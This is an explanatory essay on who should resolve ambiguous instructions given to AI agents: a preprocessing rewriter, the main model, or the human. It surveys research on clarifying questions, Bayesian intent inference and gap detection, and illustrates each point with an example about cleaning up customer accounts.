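# Who should resolve ambiguous instructions: the preprocessor, the model or the human

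## The three places where an ambiguous instruction can be resolved

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are software functions that let it send an email, change a database record or search the web. People direct agents in ordinary language, which often leaves many details unspecified. A tool call has to be exact, so someone or something must decide what the instruction means before the agent makes the call.

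Preprocessing software can resolve an ambiguous instruction before the main model receives anything. Otherwise, the main model can resolve it, or the system can ask the person who gave it what they meant. With a chatbot, the choice rarely matters much, because the person can read the response to a wrong guess and try again. It matters more with an agent, which may act on a wrong guess and change thousands of records before anyone looks.

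Suppose a manager tells an agent with full access to the customer database, "Clean up the old customer accounts before Friday." The manager could want it to archive the accounts, delete them, or correct their formatting (inconsistent phone numbers, names in capitals). Each of these is a *reading*, an interpretation precise enough to act on. "Clean up" can mean any of the three, and nothing in the sentence favours one of them.

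### From the manager's words to a tool call

Many products pass the user's request through a *preprocessor*, meaning any software step that handles the request before the main model receives it. Some preprocessors only route the request to a suitable model or attach background documents. Others, called *rewriting layers*, replace the user's words with their own version of the request. The main model then receives only the new version, unless the pipeline also passes along the original.

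The main model then takes over, and it can fill a gap in the instruction at any turn of its loop, including a late one. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes the usual loop. The model picks a tool, fills in its parameters and receives the output, and then it calls another tool, asks the user something or gives a final answer. In the example, its first call might be a harmless search for accounts with no recent orders. It doesn't have to commit to one reading until the call that archives, deletes or edits, so it can gather evidence at little risk before then.

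Some systems use a guardrail that can block a proposed call before it is executed and ask the user to confirm. The guardrail needs to check more than the call itself, because a well-formed call can still rest on a misreading of the instruction. She and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to "handle" a payment request. The agent takes this to mean paying, but the user might have wanted to reject the request or just hear about it.

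The human comes in only when some part of the system asks. Either the preprocessor or the main model can do the asking.

### Gaps that break a task and gaps that don't

An instruction is *ambiguous* if it has two or more readings that the user could plausibly have meant. It is *underspecified* if it omits information that the task needs. The manager's sentence is both, because "clean up" has three readings and "old" has no cut-off date.

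Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, make nearly the same distinction. An ambiguous request has several valid interpretations, each leading to a potentially complete answer, while nobody can complete an underspecified one without getting the missing information. Usage varies, though, and She and colleagues treat ambiguity as a property of language and call a request underspecified when its words and context together don't determine a single course of action. Their point about context holds under either set of definitions. If the company handbook defines an old account as one with no order for two years, the cut-off isn't really missing, provided the agent can open the handbook.

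Pu and colleagues studied how agents failed on 33 simulated office tasks and identified four kinds of missing information. The manager's request may lack all four. The goal is unclear (what counts as cleaned up?), and so is a constraint (how old is old?). The input may be unclear too, if the company keeps more than one customer database. The request may also leave out context, such as an unwritten reason for the Friday deadline that everyone in the office knows.

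For someone designing a pipeline, the consequences of a gap matter more than its kind. Pu and colleagues measured those consequences directly by taking tasks that agents could do at least in part, removing pieces of information from the prompts, and running agents several times on each stripped version. They compared how many runs succeeded and whether the runs ended in the same state.

| Gap | Result of repeated runs | In the manager's request (constructed) |
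|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every run fails | The new phone-number format is in an email that the agent can't open |
| Divergent | Some runs succeed, and the end states differ | Some runs treat one year without an order as "old", others three |
| Benign | All runs reach the same successful end state | "Friday" could be this week's or next week's, and every run finishes by this week's |

Pu and colleagues produced 233 stripped versions of 13 tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software company. Of these, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent and only 15 benign. Those proportions shouldn't be applied to everyday requests, because the procedure favoured stripping passages that a model had rated as important and hard to guess. The classes also depend on the agent, and a stronger model may infer what the tested models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, could not.

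The remaining 18 versions point to a weakness in testing by repetition. When every run fails in the same way, Pu and colleagues use a language model to judge whether the stripped prompt has become a different, valid task, and they discard it if so. That's sensible when building a benchmark. But suppose the manager wanted the formatting corrected and every run archives the accounts. Because the runs agree and archiving is a fair response to "clean up", they would probably discard the case. An operator who runs a pipeline ten times and looks for disagreement would miss the same error.

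Vague wording may also be worse than leaving a detail out. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a phrase like "the file", agents often confidently made wrong assumptions, whereas an agent may notice if the detail is missing altogether. "Clean up" and "old" are both vague in this way.

### One instruction, settled three ways

Suppose the rewriting layer changes the manager's request to "Permanently delete all customer accounts with no orders in the past 24 months, by Thursday evening." The main model receives a clear order, so it deletes the 1,840 matching accounts without asking for clarification. This is *silent disambiguation*: the system chose a reading and acted on it without telling the user that there was a choice. It is hard to detect from the main model's log alone, which would show a precise instruction carried out as written. Rewriting layers can distort requests this way,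 but how often they do needs to be measured.

Suppose the sentence reaches the main model unchanged. The model searches the database and finds the same 1,840 accounts. It also finds that last year's clean-up moved inactive accounts to an archive, and that the deletion tool has no undo. Archiving looks like the better choice. The model could archive the accounts without telling the manager, or it could proceed on a *stated assumption*, telling the manager that it is archiving accounts with no orders in two years, as was done last year, and that it can restore them. The manager can then object, and the damage from a wrong guess is small.

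Or the agent can ask a *clarifying question*, whose answer decides between readings or supplies missing information. Here it asks the manager whether to archive the accounts or delete them. The manager replies that it should do neither, because on Friday the company moves to a new billing system that rejects badly formatted phone numbers. So the model's well-supported guess would have been wrong. The question was also flawed, because it offered only two of the three readings, and a manager in a hurry might have just picked one. If the manager had been travelling until Friday night, an agent that waited for the answer would have missed the deadline.

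### OpenAI's deep research pipeline

Deep research is a ChatGPT feature that searches many sources and writes a report with citations. OpenAI launched it in February 2025. It's a useful case because OpenAI has publicly described its stages and offered developers a version without some of them.

OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for developers, describes three steps that deep research follows in ChatGPT. First, an intermediate model asks the user about goals, preferences and constraints. Then an intermediate model combines the original request and the answers into a longer, more detailed prompt. Finally, the research model starts work from that prompt. The guide gives gpt-4.1 as an example of an intermediate model.

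The version in OpenAI's API, which developers use to call models from their own software, had neither of the first two steps. Its two research models needed a complete prompt because they began work without asking for more context or filling in what was missing. OpenAI shut both down on 23 July 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page, though its developer guide still described them a month later. OpenAI has since directed developers doing multi-step research to a general model at a high reasoning setting.

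The ChatGPT flow has changed too. As of late November 2026, OpenAI's help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, describes how ChatGPT may ask clarifying questions and then shows a research plan. The user can edit the plan before work begins and can interrupt at any time to change the focus. OpenAI announced the editable plan on 10 February 2026 in *Updates to deep research*. The plan serves much the same purpose as a stated assumption, except that the user sees it before the work starts. The help page doesn't mention a rewriting step, so it's unclear whether one still runs.

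OpenAI published sample instructions for developers who wanted to add the missing steps themselves. The sample rewriter must keep every detail the user gave, invent none that the user left out, and mark any missing essential detail as open-ended. This works well for research because a researcher who doesn't know the user's budget for a surfboard can cover several price ranges. It doesn't work for the manager's request because the agent has to choose between archiving and deleting.

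Following the same sample, the rewriter writes in the first person, as the user, and adds requests about tables, headings and preferred sources. The research model therefore receives requests in the user's voice that the user never made. These additions are mild, but the model can't reliably tell which parts of the prompt came from the user, and an invented instruction to delete something would be just as hard to detect.

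### The operator's part in every option

The *operator* is the company or developer that builds the product, configures the pipeline and sets its defaults. OpenAI is the operator for deep research in ChatGPT, while the developer of a product built on the API is its operator and decides whether to include a clarifying step. The Decoder's *OpenAI is teaching developers how to build deep research agents* describes a sample design from OpenAI with four agents, for triage, clarification, instruction-writing and research. A developer who builds only the research agent creates a product without clarifying questions.

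The operator still influences the outcome when the model or the human decides. If the main model picks the reading, it works under the operator's standing instructions ("when in doubt, archive") and with the tools the operator chose. If the operator leaves out the deletion tool, the model cannot carry out one of the manager's three readings.

Whether a model can ask the user questions also depends on the operator. Pu and colleagues had to give their agents a special tool for doing so. Under OpenAI's guide, the research models in the API accepted only a short list of tools for searching and analysing data, so developers had no ordinary way to add one for asking questions. The guide also required developers to switch off approval prompts for external data tools, on the grounds that these tools only read data. Switching off approval for that reason is sound for research but would be reckless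 for an agent that can delete accounts.

In practice, default settings determine much of when ChatGPT asks the user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 14 September 2026 announce that new connections to health data will follow the user's general plugin setting. For anyone who has never changed it, that setting is "Allow low-risk actions", so ChatGPT can use the data when relevant without asking each time. It still asks before a sensitive action such as emailing someone a training plan based on the data. OpenAI justifies this on the grounds that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen not to be asked each time. That's a reasonable way to pick a default, but it also applies to new users who would have chosen to be asked and never open the settings.

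A permission prompt of this kind concerns whether the agent may act, rather than what the user meant, but it can also expose a misunderstanding. If the manager saw "Allow deletion of 1,840 accounts?", they would know at once that the agent had misunderstood. OpenAI has also added extra monitoring to GPT-6 Astra, released to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026, to look for cases where an agent may have misread its instructions. The system may then pause or stop the conversation so that the user can decide how to proceed. Here the operator hands the question back to the human after the model has already chosen a reading.

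### What each place can know

A preprocessor usually has little information beyond the text. In OpenAI's sample code, the intermediate model receives only the user's message and the operator's instructions. It can flag "clean up" as vague, but it can't find out that last year's clean-up used an archive. An operator could give it the conversation history or access to the database, but each addition adds delay and expense, and eventually the preprocessor is doing the main model's job.

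The main model can look things up. She and colleagues describe its context as the user's request, the documentation for the available tools, and the history of earlier calls with their results, to which an operator can add long-term memory or retrieved documents. With this context, the model can settle many questions of fact, such as which accounts are inactive or whether the agent can undo a deletion, and can find a preference that somebody wrote down. But if nobody recorded the link between the clean-up and the new billing system, the model won't find it by searching more files.

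Only the manager can settle a preference that was never expressed, but the manager may not know that sixty of the inactive accounts still owe the company money. A preprocessor that asks its question before anything has opened the database can't mention those accounts. The main model can check the database first and include them in its question, and the manager may well give a different answer.

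## Inferring what the user meant

An agent that has read the files still has to work out which reading the manager meant. It will rarely find proof, so it makes sense to use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each reading is, given the manager's words and everything else the agent knows. The agent starts with a probability for each reading (the *prior*). It multiplies each prior by how likely the new evidence would be if that reading were right (the *likelihood*), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The rescaled numbers are the *posterior*.

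### The calculation for the manager's request

Suppose the agent gives archiving a prior of 0.5, deleting 0.3 and correcting the formatting 0.2. It then finds a company policy that customer records must be kept for seven years. Companies that archive accounts often do so because of such a policy, so the likelihood is high for archiving and much lower for the other two readings. Suppose instead that the agent finds no policy but does find a support ticket in which former customers ask the company to delete their data. All the numbers are invented.

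| Reading | Prior | Likelihood of the policy | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Likelihood of the ticket | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.048 | 0.024 | 0.08 |
| Delete | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| Correct | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.02 |

The same sentence from the same manager most probably means "archive" in one case and "delete" in the other. Whether a probability of 0.80 or 0.90 is enough to act on depends on how bad a mistake would be.

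The result is only as accurate as the likelihoods, and the 0.125 for correcting the formatting looks too low, since a retention policy doesn't stop anyone from fixing phone numbers. If the policy were as likely under that reading as under archiving, the posterior would be 0.63 for archiving, 0.12 for deleting and 0.25 for correcting.

An agent that found both the policy and the ticket could multiply all three numbers for each reading, which gives deletion 0.77 and archiving 0.22. This assumes that the two documents are independent, but the policy might make an exception for customers who ask for deletion, or it might override such requests, and the agent would have to read it to find out. The calculation also gives no probability to readings that aren't on the list, so the three posteriors would add up to one even if the manager wanted duplicate accounts merged.

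Recent models can do Bayesian arithmetic when given the numbers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gave models exact priors and likelihoods for an invented world of protein classes, then compared their answers with the correct posterior. Models that could reason before answering came very close. With reasoning switched off, they ended up putting over 30 percentage points less probability on the right class than an exact Bayesian agent did.

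Filbry and colleagues also asked models for the probabilities of related events. Answers from separate chats contradicted each other in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and type of contradiction. In a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. So a preprocessor and a main model may well disagree if each estimates the chance that the user meant "delete" in its own call, and passing along one explicit set of probabilities would be safer.

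The agent has to derive its own prior for "clean up", though, from some theory of how people talk and act, even if the theory is only implicit in its training.

### Why the manager chose these words

In one theory, listeners work out what a speaker meant by considering the words the speaker could have used but didn't. *Predicting pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) developed this idea into what is now called the *rational speech act* model. In this model, a listener applies Bayes' rule to the possible meanings and gets the likelihoods by assuming that speakers prefer words that narrow down the possibilities.

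*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) works through the standard example, in which a speaker uses a single word to point out one of three objects (a blue square, a blue circle and a green square). A literal listener who hears "blue" gives each blue object a probability of 0.5. But a speaker who meant the blue circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else. In the model, that speaker says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third of the time, while a speaker who meant the blue square says "blue" half the time. A listener who hears "blue" and takes these rates into account gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4.

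In the manager's case, "clean up" fits all three readings, and each reading also has its own exact phrase. If all the phrases take equal effort, the model predicts that a speaker will say "clean up" a quarter of the time whichever reading they have in mind, so each reading keeps its prior probability. But "correct the formatting of" takes more effort to say than "archive" or "delete". If that makes the exact phrase half as appealing, a manager who wants the formatting corrected says "clean up" 40% of the time, and the probability of that reading rises from 0.20 to 0.29, just above that of deletion.

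To test this model on people, Frank and Goodman had one group bet on which word a speaker would use, and another on which object a speaker meant. The model's predictions correlated with the listeners' bets at 0.99. But Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* that reasoning about the speaker could single out an object in only about 17% of those trials. In three experiments of their own, the model fitted listeners' responses no better than a baseline that used only literal meaning and the prior. Speakers chose informative words, but listeners rarely took advantage of this.

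The finding about speakers matters more for an agent, because the agent is the listener and its designers can choose how it reasons. The theory is also weakest on this point. Speakers in these games could see every object and had only a few words to choose from, but a manager typing an instruction between meetings may never have noticed that "clean up" has three readings.

People misjudge their own clarity even when they know their words are ambiguous. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), the psychologists Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly told speakers that sentences such as "Angela shot the man with the gun" were ambiguous, then had them say the sentences while trying to convey one meaning. Schonwlad reports in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information* that when speakers thought the listener had understood, they were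 wrong 46% of the time. The speakers hadn't chosen the sentences they read out, so the 46% won't carry over to office requests, but an agent still shouldn't infer much from a user sounding sure of being understood.

A strong prior can also outweigh the wording. In the shapes example, a listener who already thinks the blue circle is more than 1.5 times as likely as the blue square will pick the circle on hearing "blue", even though the speaker's choice of word favors the square. A model that has mostly seen "clean up" used for deleting things could make the same kind of mistake.

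### Learning a goal from what a person does

People also reveal what they want through their actions. An *assistance game* is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working towards a shared goal that only the person knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known version. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity that only the person can see. The machine observes the person's actions and updates its probabilities for the possible values of that quantity. The paper proves that the best pair of strategies needs only the current state of the world and these probabilities.

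Because the reward is shared, the person has a reason to teach the robot. In one example, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Someone who values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49 would make two paperclips if they were working alone. A robot that starts with no idea of their preference and expects people to act as if alone would conclude that they strongly prefer paperclips and would make 90, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their own items are worth 0.02 less, but a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50.

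This depends on the robot knowing whether the person is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, describe a robot learning whether it may walk on the grass. Someone just walking home might take the pavement even if the grass is allowed. A robot that mistakes this for a lesson will conclude that the grass is forbidden.

Milli and Dragan prove that mistaking ordinary behaviour for a deliberate lesson is at least as harmful as the reverse. A literal robot, which treats all behaviour as ordinary, does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who isn't teaching, since teachers only depart from ordinary behaviour in ways that help it. With someone who isn't teaching, no robot does better than the literal one, which is designed for that person. They then compared the literal robot with one that expects to be taught, using data from sixty people who had moved through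 a simple grid world, some of them told that a learner would see their route. The literal robot did slightly better even with the people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

If the manager archives two accounts by hand in the morning, the agent should treat this as weak evidence of what the manager meant, since those two accounts may just have needed archiving.

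Assistance games also assume that the goal stays fixed, and the standard version assumes there is only one human. Neither assumption holds in an office, where users may change their minds mid-task and the company's lawyers and former customers may not want what the manager wants. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) shows that people with differing aims may have reason to mislead a machine that is learning from all of them.

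Computation is another obstacle. *AssistanceZero* (2025) notes that earlier work had mostly handled about ten possible goals or fewer. It scales the approach to roughly 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals in a Minecraft-like building game. But *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still describes the full planning problem as intractable at run time, and solves it exactly only when a single step can resolve the machine's uncertainty.

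*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, a system that infers a person's goal from their words and actions together. CLIPS models the person as having a plan for both parties and mentioning only a few important steps of it. For each possible goal, it works out what the person would probably do, and a language model scores how likely their words would be under that plan. When someone says "Can you pass me the red key?" and there are several red keys, their movements help show which one they need. CLIPS inferred goals more accurately than GPT-4V and came close to human judgments. However, it could list every possible goal in advance, which an office agent can't do.

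### Four kinds of evidence and how they mislead

Earlier messages in a conversation often make clear what an ambiguous instruction means, but some of those messages are the agent's own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that an assistant shouldn't treat its own actions as evidence about what a person wants. An assistant that has stood still so far, and counts that as part of the person's plan, may conclude that the person wants something that needs no help. An office agent could make a similar mistake if it wrote "I'll get the accounts ready for archiving" and an hour later took that as the manager's wish. A long shared history may also make users less careful. Carter, Epley and colleagues found in *Closeness communication bias increased egocentrism among friends versus strangers* that people overestimated how well they had conveyed an ambiguous phrase, and did so more with a friend or spouse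 than with a stranger. It's plausible that the same happens with a familiar agent, but this is a guess.

**Files** record what the company requires or did before. Last year's clean-up used the archive because of the circumstances at the time, and a policy may be out of date or cover a different kind of record. Someone other than the manager may have written the file, as with the customers' ticket.

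A stored preference such as "never delete, always archive" could date from an incident with supplier invoices and have nothing to do with customers. *IntPro* (2026), a system that infers intent partly from a user's history, stores each past intent with an explanation that includes what the user did, the goal behind it and the cue that revealed it. That seems better than storing the preference alone, because the agent can check whether the same cue is present now. Even so, context may only narrow down the possible purposes of an action.

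**Past corrections.** A correction shows that a guess was wrong but often leaves the reason open. If the manager restored an account that the agent had archived, archiving it may have been a mistake, or that one customer may have come back. The agent needs several corrections, combined carefully, to tell which. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated travellers who had hidden preferences about flights. After each of five recommendations, the assistant learned which flight the traveller really wanted. An exact Bayesian assistant improved from 58% accuracy after one round to 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, barely above chance, and most of the other models also improved little after the first round.

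Those models are now old, and Filbry and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning would help a lot. Training also helped. The same Gemma model reached 76% after learning to imitate the Bayesian assistant's guesses. Without this training, models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option, according to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*. In Bayesian terms, they keep relying on their prior however much the user reveals.

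Inferring what the user meant depends on evidence that already exists. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) observes that approaches to intent inference, from Bayesian methods to language-model pipelines, resolve ambiguity using only prior actions and the text of the instruction.

### What research agents do when the question leaves something out

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when an agent has to fill in details that the user left out. Its test, UNDERSPEC-DR, uses agents that do the same kind of work as ChatGPT's deep research.

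Three junior researchers in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science spent two weeks putting questions from their own work to an agent called DR Tulu, rewording each one until the answer satisfied them. This produced 203 pairs of first and final wordings, and in 176 of them the final wording contained information missing from the first. Of those 176 first wordings, 45% lacked scope (a period, place or population), 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as a comparison or a format; some lacked more than one. The 176 out of 203 isn't a rate for questions in general, because the researchers handed over only conversations in which the first answer had disappointed them.

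Wen and colleagues then had a language model strip the same kinds of information from questions in three benchmarks, and checked the results by hand. To test whether such rewrites were realistic, they asked another model to distinguish them from the researchers' own first attempts. It was right only 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another. Three agents answered both the complete and the stripped questions, and a judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored every answer against what the complete question asked for.

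| Benchmark | Agent | Complete question | No preferences | No scope | Vague terms | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu-8B | 79.1 | 69.4 | 61.5 | 56.5 | 29.4 |
| | GPT-5.4 with tools | 61.0 | 49.6 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 21.5 |
| | Tongyi-DR | 84.0 | 76.3 | 68.1 | 62.4 | 33.4 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu-8B | 47.7 | 50.4 | 43.1 | 43.8 | 30.8 |
| | GPT-5.4 with tools | 52.4 | 49.5 | 48.9 | 49.6 | 37.7 |
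| | Tongyi-DR | 43.8 | 41.4 | 35.7 | 39.5 | 20.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu-8B | 45.7 | 44.1 | 40.7 | 35.8 | 25.8 |
| | GPT-5.4 with tools | 39.1 | 38.7 | 35.9 | 32.5 | 21.4 |
| | Tongyi-DR | 43.1 | 42.3 | 39.0 | 35.0 | 25.9 |

The scores are averages out of 100. Not every question contained every kind of information, so the columns cover somewhat different sets of questions. The significance tests, however, compared matched pairs. Removing everything cut scores by 26% to 65%, significantly in all nine rows. Removing scope alone significantly lowered scores in seven rows, blurring the terms alone did so in seven, and removing preferences did so in four.

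Some of this loss was unavoidable, because no agent can reliably guess a missing detail. One question was about using nebulised tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question didn't mention the tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 83 to 42. Other omissions did no harm. When "moderate-to-severe" was missing from a question about treating eczema with methotrexate, the answer covered severe cases anyway and kept its perfect score.

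These agents mostly failed to notice that something was missing. The next table shows the percentage of runs on fully stripped questions, rounded to whole numbers, in which the agent asked the user, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing.

| Benchmark (asked / assumed / unaware) | DR Tulu-8B | GPT-5.4 with tools | Tongyi-DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 0 / 13 / 87 | 18 / 8 / 74 | 1 / 6 / 93 |
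| ScholarQA-Bench | 1 / 13 / 86 | 13 / 14 / 73 | 1 / 16 / 84 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 1 / 51 / 48 | 13 / 33 / 55 | 2 / 18 / 80 |

The agents' prompts included no warning that a question might be incomplete, and none of the agents had a separate clarifying stage like the one in ChatGPT's deep research. Adding such a stage could change the figures considerably.

In three of the four kinds of stripped question, answers that stated an assumption lost more points than answers from agents that didn't notice the gap. As Wen and colleagues suggest, agents probably notice the worst gaps and miss the mild ones, which they can often fill correctly by luck or habit. The result therefore doesn't show that stating an assumption makes answers worse.

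The agents' searches suggest that they filled in some missing details from the model's training. With stripped questions, a smaller share of the words in their search queries came from the user's question. In most cases, a larger share didn't appear in the question, earlier searches or the documents found so far. The agents also found more new documents but didn't draw on them more when wording later searches.

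Checking the citations would not have caught these errors. Wen and colleagues measured how often a cited document supported the claim attached to it, for the two agents that cite sources. With everything removed from the question, the rate went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and neither change was significant. DR Tulu's citations were poor to begin with, but they were no worse when it answered the wrong question. A citation check compares a claim with its source, not with what the user meant. An agent that archived the manager's 1,840 accounts and correctly cited the seven-year retention policy would pass, even though the manager wanted the phone numbers reformatted.

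## Detecting that an instruction needs clarification

Most of the research agents that Wen and colleagues tested answered incomplete questions without detecting that anything was missing. An agent can't ask about a gap it hasn't detected, so a pipeline needs a detector, a step that checks whether the instruction and the evidence still leave a choice open. A detector can let a real gap through, which is a *miss*, or prompt a question about something that was already clear, which is a *false alarm*.

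Researchers usually report recall, precision and F1. *Recall* is the share of real gaps that the detector finds, and *precision* is the share of its questions that concern a real gap. *F1* combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. If the manager's request has three gaps, and the agent asks one question about each of two gaps and two questions that concern no real gap, recall is 0.67, precision is 0.5 and F1 is 0.57.

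### Asking the model directly

The simplest way to detect an unclear instruction is to tell the model in the prompt to ask if something is unclear. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this using 419 programming problems. Two doctoral students deleted one to three details from each problem and wrote the question that would recover each one. At every turn, the model must either ask one question or write the program.

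Models that get this instruction still ask too little. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) later tested GPT-5.5 on ClarifyCodeBench. Of the model's questions, 59% matched a deleted detail, but it found only 15% of the deleted details. In the original ClarifyCodeBench tests, more reasoning improved the programs but helped models find few additional missing details.

The wording of the request may affect how many ambiguities a model finds. *Two Surfaces of Ambiguity* (Liu and Erdelt, 2026) gave models questions about databases and told them to "List every ambiguity you can identify." Recall was between 57% and 63%. A model that has to produce a list can't go straight to answering the question, which may explain part of the difference from ClarifyCodeBench, though the tasks also differ.

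The three open-weight models in that study found 85% to 92% of the gaps in what the user wanted, such as a vague term or an unstated ranking criterion. They found only about 30% of the choices that come up while writing the query, such as what to do with missing values. A model asked about the manager's request would probably flag "clean up" and "old", but it might miss accounts that have no order date.

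### Comparing several solutions

Another method is to have the model do the task several times and check whether the results behave differently. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version for code. The model writes some test inputs, and a simple program makes more by altering them, for example by adding one to a number. The model then writes several programs for the same request, and the system runs them all on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, the system treats the request as ambiguous and has the model write a question based on the conflicting programs. When ten people answered the questions, GPT-4's success rate on a set of short Python problems rose from 71% to 81%.

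Suppose the manager asks for a script that lists every account with no orders in the past two years. One program finds the date of each account's last order and lists the account if that date is more than two years ago. Another counts the orders from the past two years and lists the account if there are none. (The example is constructed.)

| Test account | Program using the last order date | Program counting recent orders |
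|---|---|---|
| Last order three years ago | Listed | Listed |
| Last order a month ago | Not listed | Not listed |
| Opened last week, no orders yet | Not listed | Listed |

The programs agree on the first two accounts. The new customer has no last order date, so the first program skips the account, while the second counts zero orders and lists it. The system can turn that difference into a question: "Should the list include customers who have never ordered, such as someone who opened an account last week?" Few people would spot the problem by reading the manager's sentence.

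In ClarifyGPT, Mu and colleagues assume that generated programs behave differently because the request has several readings. But a bug in one program can cause a false alarm. The method also misses a gap in the request if every program is based on the same assumption, just as repeated runs of an agent can all produce the same wrong reading. On ClarifyCodeBench, only 17% of ClarifyGPT's questions, averaged over four recent models, matched a detail that had been deleted from the request.

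CONTRA, which Fang and colleagues published in October 2026, starts from possible questions instead. It works in three stages:

1. **Discovery.** The model proposes questions over several rounds, sometimes seeing the earlier ones and sometimes starting afresh. It stops after two rounds with nothing new, or at a set limit, and then writes two plausible answers to each question.
2. **Qualification.** The model drops questions that don't affect what the program must do. It also drops those that the request already answers, but it has to quote the passage that answers them. For each remaining question, it writes three programs for each of the two answers, and the system runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. A group's output counts only if at least two of its three programs agree. The question survives if the two groups give different outputs on at least one input.
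3. **Selection.** Before each question, the model rereads the conversation and either picks a question that still needs an answer or stops. It can ask five at most.

In the account example, CONTRA would write three programs that include customers who have never ordered and three that leave them out. If one of the six had a bug, the other two in its group would outvote it. The gap would show up even if the model always skipped those customers by default. However, this only works if the model identified the question during discovery.

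Fang and colleagues compared four methods, running each on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives averages over the four models, in percent.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 41.6 | 19.3 | 25.3 |
| Separate detecting agent | 33.0 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6 | 28.3 | 20.4 |
| CONTRA | 45.4 | 38.0 | 41.2 |

CONTRA did best on every measure but still missed 62% of the deleted details. The questions that passed qualification covered 50% of the details. The selection stage reduced this to 38% but raised precision from 22% to 45%.

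CONTRA barely improved the programs. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it led to a correct program on 57.3% of the incomplete tasks, compared with 56.1% when the model decided for itself whether to ask. With GPT-5.5, the figures were 64.6% and 62.5%. These gains are small for a method that requires writing six programs per candidate question. A lighter version checks only the questions it is about to ask, which cut the number of checks by 66% to 96%. F1 hardly changed for three of the models but fell from 50.5% to 35.7% for Gemini.

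The precision figures probably understate how well all four methods did, because a sensible question counts as a false alarm if it asks about something other than a deleted detail. Liu and Erdelt gave credit for any question about a real ambiguity, and nearly all their methods scored 90% or more. An operator comparing two detectors should check what each study counted as a false alarm.

Liu and Erdelt also found that asking the model directly catches different gaps from comparing its solutions. One common gap was how to combine two tables when some records have no match. With MiniMax-M2.5, comparing sampled queries found 86% of these gaps, and asking directly found 38%. Using both methods took only three model calls and raised recall to between 61% and 72%. But the sampled queries often rounded numbers differently, and the model that compared them usually didn't ask about it.

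These methods suit code and database queries because a system can run them safely many times. An office agent can't both delete and archive the manager's accounts to compare the results. It would need a copy of the database, or tools that report what a call would do without executing it.

### Telling an unclear request from a hard task

An agent that reports 40% confidence might be unsure what the user wants, or it might understand the request and doubt that it can do the job. Asking the user helps only if the request is unclear. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) therefore has the agent give two numbers at each step. *Request uncertainty* runs from 0 (the goal is fully specified) to 1 (critical details are missing). *Action confidence* is how sure the agent is that its next action will help, given its current understanding of the goal. If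 request uncertainty reaches a threshold, normally 0.5, the agent must ask. For example, an agent about to delete the manager's accounts could be certain that the call will work but very unsure that the manager wants them deleted.

Matsnev tested this on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of them with details removed. F1, averaged over five models, was 0.2 to 0.3 higher than with methods that use a single confidence number.

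A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more incomplete requests. On the household tasks, GPT-5.1 caught 62% of the incomplete requests at a threshold of 0.25, 48% at 0.5 and only 4% at 0.75, while precision rose from 90% to 94% and then 99%. On the shopping tasks, it caught only about 10% of the incomplete requests at 0.5, and 27% of the tasks it asked about were incomplete, compared with about 50% if it had chosen tasks at random. GLM-4.7 did much better on the shopping tasks, catching 83% of the incomplete requests with 69% precision. An operator therefore has to set the threshold for each model and kind of task, using examples where the right answer is known.

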